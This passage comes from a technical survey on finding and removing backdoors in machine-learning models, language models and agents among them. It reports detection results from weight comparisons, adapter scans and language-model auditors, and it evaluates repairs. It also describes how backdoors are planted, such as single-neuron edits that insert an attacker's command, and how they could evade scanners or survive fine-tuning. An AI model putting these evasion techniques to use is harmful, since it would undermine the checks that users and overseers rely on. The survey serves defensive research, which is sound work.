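where eₜ is the vector for t, and f₀ and f₁ are the layer before and after the update. The page lists the five tokens with the highest scores. In one backdoored update, the top token in the row for "test" was "invalid", nine standard deviations above the average token. None of 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut made for comparison had it among their top five.

The first table covers all the layers in less detail. The script breaks the change in each matrix into rank-one terms, as in the method for reversing ROME edits, and lists the tokens that align best with the largest terms. Neither table requires running any text through the model. The tables can show what a backdoor does but not what triggers it.

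GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the brief and six example tasks, and estimated the probability of a security-relevant change outside the brief. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag. Bulut fixed the prompt and the threshold before building the test set, and counted only updates that had learned the intended behaviour:

| Update | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor, full fine-tune | 40 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tune | 7 of 320 |
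| Redirect to a new destination | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Main backdoor, LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

The reviewer flagged 40 of the main backdoors and described the change correctly in all 40. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the redirect. Its verdicts therefore depended on the evidence and the brief, not on a general suspicion of updates.

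The 7 false alarms in 320 are a rate of 2.2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 4%. If 1 in 100 supplied updates had this backdoor, about 28% of the flags would be correct.

Bulut designed the page using updates known to contain a redirect, and the method works best on that kind of backdoor, mainly revealing rules that replace one whole token with another. It also needs a fairly strong signal, since the reviewer flagged 15 of 16 updates when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were. The adapters changed only the attention parts of the model, so the last feed-forward layer stayed the same and the second table was empty.

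### Simpler comparisons did as well or better

A short rule-based script that read the same page also flagged 40 of the 47 main backdoors. It raised more false alarms, 26 in 320, but across all the groups in Bulut's main comparison its balanced accuracy was 88.8%, against 92.8% for the language model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

However, the script's threshold did not transfer to a larger model. In a small trial on a version of Gemma with 1 billion parameters, the script wrongly flagged 17 of 27 clean updates. GPT-6 Astra, given the same prompt as before, flagged none of the clean updates and found all nine backdoored ones.

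Comparing outputs worked better than comparing weights. Bulut ran the base and updated models on the six example tasks, supplying the reference answers so that neither model had to generate text. A second page listed the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely at the same point in at least three tasks. Using this page, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of 48 backdoored adapters. It wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean fine-tunes and 1 of 48 clean adapters.

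None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the comparison still worked because training had spread the backdoor's effect slightly beyond it. On ordinary prompts, "invalid" had become more likely wherever "test" appeared in the answer, though not likely enough to be output. A single-neuron edit does not cause this shift while its detector is inactive, so the result supports comparing outputs to find trained backdoors but not edits in general.

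Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could try to spread the backdoor over parts of the model that the page covers poorly. The script also writes the page from weights that the supplier controls, and Bulut did not test whether a supplier could use them to show the reviewer misleading text.

### Scanning adapters

An adapter is already a difference from the base model, so an examiner can analyse it without subtracting anything. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. One of them is the share of the largest singular value,

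σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

The largest singular value's share of the total is 0.8 when the values are 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 when they are 4, 3 and 3. The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in fewer directions because it links one simple trigger to one response.

In one study, researchers trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all 100 correctly, and the result was the same in each of three model families. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate for any one family could be as high as 5.8%. Each family also needed its own classifier and labelled examples. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, and none of the attackers tried to avoid detection.

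This shows that attention weights can contain evidence of a backdoor, even though Bulut's reviewer found none there. But the evidence may be specific to one kind of adapter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors in adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one weight statistic separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its AUC was only 0.65, because the random starting weights affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. This AUC is imprecise because the test on the larger model included only four clean adapters.

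The detection threshold also has to suit the adapter's rank, which is the smaller dimension of LoRA's two matrices. A threshold chosen for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A scanner could correct for this by reading the rank from the adapter's settings file.

Lelle's behavioural test transferred better. It puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts and checks whether any makes the classifier answer "harmless". Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it found 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The original trigger cited one numbered internet standard, and the backdoor also responded to citations of other standards in the same series. With a trigger made of common words, one of the test's two measures failed completely, so scanning can't depend on every backdoor being this easy to set off.

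### A large difference is not proof of tampering

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studies direct edits with Neural Sentinel, a system that both plants them and looks for them. To plant an edit, it repeatedly finds the row of weights that most influences the desired output and changes it slightly. Tanveer tried this on 18 language models with between 124 million and 31 billion parameters. Eight produced the exact target text in the main runs, and three more did after a change of trigger or step size.

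The edit to Phi-2 changed about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models had the same top choice for the next token at every position. Comparing their weights exposed the edit immediately. Neural Sentinel measures how much each row of a weight matrix has changed and flags any row more than three standard deviations above the average. The highest-scoring row in Phi-2 was 226 standard deviations above it.

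That score is a poor measure of how serious the edit is. If only one row out of N has changed, its score is √(N − 1), however small the change. With about 51,200 rows, the score would be about 226. The method flagged all seven pairs of original and edited models that Tanveer examined, including three in which the planted text did not appear during testing.

The scores become harder to interpret when the model has also had ordinary fine-tuning. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and searched two of them for memorised text from the backdoor:

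| Version | Highest row score | Matrices changed | Samples containing the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 20.4 | 3 | 0 of 39 |
| Backdoor planted by training | 14.6 | 196 | 31 of 39 |
| Harmless fine-tune | 14.1 | 196 | – |

All three versions exceed the threshold, so the flag alone can't distinguish an attack from legitimate work. The direct edit stands out because it changed only three matrices, but an attacker could hide this by also fine-tuning the whole model. The last column supports the earlier suspicion that scanners that look for memorised text, such as Microsoft's, would miss direct edits, but there is only one example of each kind.

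Tanveer also tried to plant edits that would pass the comparison, for instance by keeping every row's score below 3 or spreading the change over many rows. None of the nine completed attempts produced the exact target text. This suggests that an edit is harder to plant if it must also pass the comparison, at least with this method and within 2,000 to 5,000 steps.

Neural Sentinel can also scan a model without the original. It tries rare and special tokens as triggers and checks whether the replies contain requests to run programs or download files. Tanveer tested this scan on 22 models, five of which had been tampered with. It labelled four of those five "backdoored", its strongest verdict, and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". The "backdoored" verdict therefore produced no false alarms in this test, although its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16%. A user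 who also rejected "suspicious" models would have rejected all 22. Tanveer had adjusted the rules using some of the same models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

### Language models as auditors

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, asked two language models to inspect complete models without a trusted copy or a summary page. The edited models contained Lazarus, an attack on AI agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer. Lazarus overwrites fewer than ten neurons that contribute almost nothing to ordinary output. When the trigger appears, each overwritten neuron adds one token of the attacker's command. In an 8-billion-parameter model, overwriting seven neurons was enough to make the model predict the full command in at least 98.8% of recorded test cases with the trigger.

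The auditors could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined":

| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

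GPT-6 Astra found more of the edits than Claude Opus 5.5, but it never classified a model as clean, so it could not be used to approve one. Claude Opus 5.5 gave clear answers more often, but 47 of the 143 models it classified as clean had been edited.

Zeng and colleagues then turned some of the auditors' methods for finding the edits into fixed measurements. One tests whether a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are unusually large or small for its layer. Others detect features of the attack's design, such as an output that points almost exactly at one token. A classifier combining five measurements found 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. The test models came from the same attack and the same three base models as the training examples, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect other edits.

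All 114 edited models were versions of three public models, so comparing their fingerprints with those of the official releases would easily have exposed every one. Audits without a trusted copy are useful when no official version exists, or when a supplier has also made legitimate changes. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing an update with its declared base model whenever possible, because fine-tuning and compression change many weights slightly, while their attack changes a few weights a lot.

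### Changes made before the trusted copy

If the file should match the trusted copy exactly, a fingerprint check catches any edit made after the publisher signed it, including the single-neuron, factual and face recognition edits described earlier. If the publisher has legitimately updated the model, comparing weights works best for finding edits concentrated in a few rows or directions, such as Sparse Backdoor's at the strengths tested so far. A backdoor that training has spread across many layers looks more like legitimate fine-tuning. To find it, a reviewer needs to know what the update was for, or to compare outputs on suitable tasks.

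Comparing a file with a trusted copy cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the trusted copy. If an employee planted it during training, the official release contains it, the signature is valid, and the user's file is identical to the release. The same is true of the hidden keys that Goldwasser, Bogdanov and their colleagues plant in a network's random numbers. A supplier's update can also inherit a backdoor from the base model without adding anything suspicious.

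If a company finds a backdoor in its finished model and has signed and kept copies from during training, it can test those copies with the backdoor's trigger. This may show roughly when the backdoor appeared, which would narrow down the data or code to examine. A customer who receives only the finished model can't do this.

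## Can a model be made safe without finding the edit?

An owner who can't tell whether someone has edited a model can treat every model as suspect and change its weights, alter its inputs, control its training, or limit what its answers can do. Each option stops some edits, but removal can be proven only for fairly simple tasks. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues write that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem.

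### Pruning and rebuilding layers

Pruning neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate should work well against a basic single-neuron edit, as it did against the data-free backdoor of Cao and colleagues. To avoid this pruning, an attacker could let the edited neuron respond weakly to some ordinary inputs, much as Hong and colleagues avoided idle neurons. But this would slightly change those inputs' scores, and an owner with a record of earlier outputs could notice.

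Tyukin and colleagues recommend pruning a model before release to remove the spare neurons that an attacker would otherwise overwrite. Making layers narrower also leaves the attacker fewer dimensions, though the attacker can make up for this by moving the trigger further out.

TrojAI scored repairs by *fidelity*, which multiplies the share of the attack's success that a repair removes by the share of the model's accuracy that it keeps. A repair that halves the attack success rate and keeps 90% of the accuracy scores 0.45. For clean models, only the accuracy counts. One team compared three methods on image classifiers:

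| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal features | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

After simple pruning, clean models were right only about half the time, a serious loss for an owner whose model probably has no backdoor. The other two methods don't change the weights. They use a second network that compares each input's internal features with those of 300 reference images, then either rejects the input or rewrites its features. That network was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors triggered by a patch, so its results may not apply to other kinds of edit. Correction also worked better when the reference images came from the same domain. In a separate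 test, the attack success rate after correction was 18% with those images and 29% with images from another domain.

Other TrojAI teams rebuilt parts of the model. MergeGuard gradually replaces the ReLU between two fully connected layers with a linear function, then multiplies the two layers into one. This would remove the threshold that keeps a single-neuron edit in those layers inactive. MergeGuard removed up to 15% of a transformer's parameters without reducing accuracy. SEAM first trains the model on clean data with random labels so that it loses both its ability to do the task and any backdoor, then retrains it on a small set of correctly labeled data.

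### Further training on clean data

Fine-tuning can't directly change a neuron that stays off. Small changes to its weights leave its output at zero, so the training data produce no gradient to adjust them.

Fine-tuning might still disable the edit by changing the layers before it. If the neuron's threshold lies 95% of the way to the trigger's feature vector, as in the earlier example, shortening that vector by more than 5% stops the neuron from responding. This is a geometric argument, not an experimental result, but it suggests that an owner should retrain the whole network, because training only the last layers would leave the trigger's feature vector unchanged.

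Choudhary and colleagues tested fine-tuning against Sparse Backdoor, which hides a secret direction in a classifier's fully connected layers. They retrained only those layers, making 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean images. The last column below gives the success rate of the same trigger on the unedited model, which is roughly what a complete repair should achieve:

| Images and network | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Unedited model |
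|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 99.5% | above 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 99.6% | above 99% | 18.6% |
| House numbers, ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| House numbers, Vision Transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| Traffic signs, ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
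| Traffic signs, Vision Transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning more or less removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases and had almost no effect in three. The architecture alone doesn't predict the outcome, since the ConvNet kept its backdoor on CIFAR-10 but lost it on traffic signs.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of whether the repair worked. One pass raised the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, while the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. An attacker could make the same pass before releasing the model to hide most of the accuracy drop that might reveal the edit. The proof that the edit is hard to detect would then no longer apply to the released weights.

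A better repair may be to replace the edited layers. Sparse Backdoor leaves the earlier layers untouched, so an owner could keep those and train new fully connected layers from scratch. The new layers would contain none of the attacker's edit, though the trigger might sometimes still work as an ordinary adversarial example. ETF-FT, a TrojAI method, similarly overwrites the last layer with fixed, highly symmetric weights and retrains the rest on a small clean dataset.

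### A network that gradient descent can't change

Training normally uses gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of their signature backdoor would survive further training of this kind. An owner can't feasibly produce a valid signature, so the verification circuit rejects every training example. If the circuit ends in a ReLU or a threshold, its output stays at zero, the gradient for its weights is also zero, and gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

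That argument is informal, but they also prove a more general result. An attacker can turn any network into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent doesn't change. The new network has three copies of the old one side by side, and a final unit outputs the majority answer. Suppose all three copies answer 1. The final unit adds them up and compares the total, 3, with a threshold of 1.5. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so the total is still at least 2 and the answer stays the same. Since no single weight affects the answer, every gradient is zero.

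This kind of persistence is easy to notice and undo. An owner would see that training had no effect, and anyone who read the weights would find three identical copies and could delete two. The proof also covers only training goals that depend on the network's answers, so it excludes a penalty on large weights, which changes all three copies at once. The paper leaves open whether the keys hidden in random features can survive gradient descent.

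### Adding noise to the input

An owner can also leave the model unchanged and add noise to its inputs. The usual method makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's scores. If a trigger depends on exact details, the noise destroys it in most copies. The data-free backdoor's 16-pixel switch, for example, turns off when the pixels are wrong by an average of two grey levels, so noise with a standard deviation of ten grey levels would turn it off in nearly every copy.

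Goldwasser and colleagues prove what averaging can guarantee when scores lie between −1 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of the d input values, the averaged score h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.84 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

This guarantee holds for any model, even one altered maliciously. To rule out a change of more than 0.5 in the score, σ must be about 7.7 times the distance that the trigger moves the input. The defender therefore needs to know this distance roughly, and an attacker who knows σ can design a trigger that moves the input farther.

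More noise also makes the model less accurate. If the inputs are evenly spread and the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√d to the mean error. Doubling the noise to guard against a trigger twice as large therefore doubles this limit. Averaging also takes more computation. By the paper's method, estimating the true average to within 0.1 with 99% probability takes about 1,060 runs of the model per decision.

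The guarantee can require far more noise than is needed to disable a fragile trigger. Suppose an attacker writes a signature into the lowest bits of a photograph, changing 513 colour values by one level out of 255. If each value is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the image moves by a distance of only 0.089, but the formula gives a noise standard deviation of 0.68, which would obscure the picture. In practice, noise of a few levels would scramble the signature, unless the attacker had protected it with an error-correcting code.

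A more basic weakness of averaging is that it relies on the model being right about most inputs near the one being tested, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. An attacker who targets one input can make the model wrong about that input and everything around it without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. Every noisy copy then gets the same wrong answer. Noise wouldn't help against the face recognition edits of Zehavi and colleagues either, because any ordinary photograph of the hidden person triggers them.

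### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

The 2024 paper's solution is to run the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one and work out the answer from those outputs. The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and you need 7 + 5. You can pick a random number, say 30, and use the program to compute 7 + 30, which gives 37, and 5 − 30, which gives 75. You then use it to compute 37 + 75, which gives 12. Each input looks random, so the chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

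The defence never asks the program about 7 + 5 directly, so an attacker who had tampered with that one sum would gain nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose true answers follow one of three kinds of rule:

| True answers are close to | The defence produces | How accurate the supplied model must be |
|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function of yes-or-no inputs | A complete clean model | Wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs |
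| A linear function of n numbers | One answer, within δ | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs |
| A polynomial of degree k in n numbers | One answer, within δ | Within roughly δ/(nk²)ᵏ on most inputs |

The defence guarantees practically the same result whatever model the attacker supplied, provided that model was accurate enough on average. For Fourier-heavy functions, the defence produces a model that is almost impossible to distinguish from one drawn from a clean source. For the other two, each answer is within δ of a clean model's answer, except with negligible probability. The defender can check the supplied model's average accuracy with a few labelled examples, but must assume that the true answers follow the rule and that inputs are evenly distributed.

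If yes and no are written as +1 and −1, any function of yes/no inputs is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of some of the inputs. The function is Fourier-heavy, or τ-heavy, if every non-zero weight has a size of at least τ. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs are examples. The defence queries the model to find which parities have large weights, then re-estimates their weights from labelled data. If the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the true weight, so the defence won't miss a true parity or include a false one.

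The accuracy requirement is strict. In a decision tree of depth at most three, every weight is a multiple of 1/4, so τ is 1/4 and the supplied model can be wrong on at most 1 input in 2,304.

For a linear rule, the defence picks two random points on a straight line through the input and extrapolates the model's answers back to it. If the model gives 3 at a distance of 10 and 5 at a distance of 20, the answer at the input is 1. The defence repeats this with other lines and takes the median, which discards the few lines that pass through tampered points. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defence needs no labelled data. But extrapolation magnifies small errors, so with 100 inputs the supplied model has to be about 2,000 times as precise as the final answer. If the noise in the true labels isn't malicious, a refined version that uses some labelled data magnifies errors less and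 stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

The defender has to assume something about the task. If the true answers have no pattern, querying the model teaches the defender no more than the same number of labelled examples would, so the defender might as well train a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether the method can extend to broader patterns common in real data. Photographs and text are not evenly distributed and don't follow any of these three rules, so the results don't yet protect the image classifiers and language models that most of the attacks target.

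### Proving how the model was trained

A supplier can instead prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data and obtained exactly the weights it delivered. The proof would fail if someone had edited the weights after training, whether the edit changed one neuron, a fact or a whole layer. It wouldn't expose poisoned examples in the agreed data, a backdoor in the agreed architecture, or a later change to the weights in memory.

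The supplier also must not control the random numbers, because that control is enough to plant the hidden keys described earlier. If the client doesn't supply the numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the supplier prove it drew them properly or having several servers generate them together. In a simple version of the second method, each server commits to a secret string of bits before any server reveals its string. The servers then combine the strings by taking the parity of the bits in each position. The result is random if at least one server is honest.

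Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training. The three-hour check by Bell and colleagues was for a simple classifier, so we can't infer much from it about how long a large network would take. A harder problem is that many clients hire a supplier for its expertise. If the supplier chooses the data and the algorithm, a proof that it followed its plan doesn't show that the plan was safe.

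### Votes and limits on decisions

An owner who buys models from several suppliers can have the models vote. If only one of three has a signature backdoor, the other two don't respond to the signature and outvote it. The same applies if one of three face recognition systems has been tampered with to hide a person. The vote is less reliable when a trigger also works on clean models. The Sparse Backdoor triggers fooled unedited versions of the same networks between 0.3% and 28.6% of the time. If they fooled two independent clean models equally often, at least one would agree with the tampered model in between 0.6% and 49% of cases. Three models fine-tuned from the same base offer much less protection, since they could all inherit the same backdoor.

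An owner can also limit the effect of any one answer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a tax office that accepts, without further checks, every return its model classifies as honest, which makes a backdoor as valuable as possible. Suppose instead that the bank in the earlier loan example had staff review a random 5% of approved applications. If the loan company sold 100 altered profiles, the chance that staff would review none of them is about 0.6%. Unlike an ordinary test set, this sample comes from real use and so can include triggered inputs. Reviewers would still have to recognise a bad approval, and a customer who used the backdoor only once would have a 95% chance of avoiding review. Capping the size of loan the model can approve alone would limit the loss in those cases.
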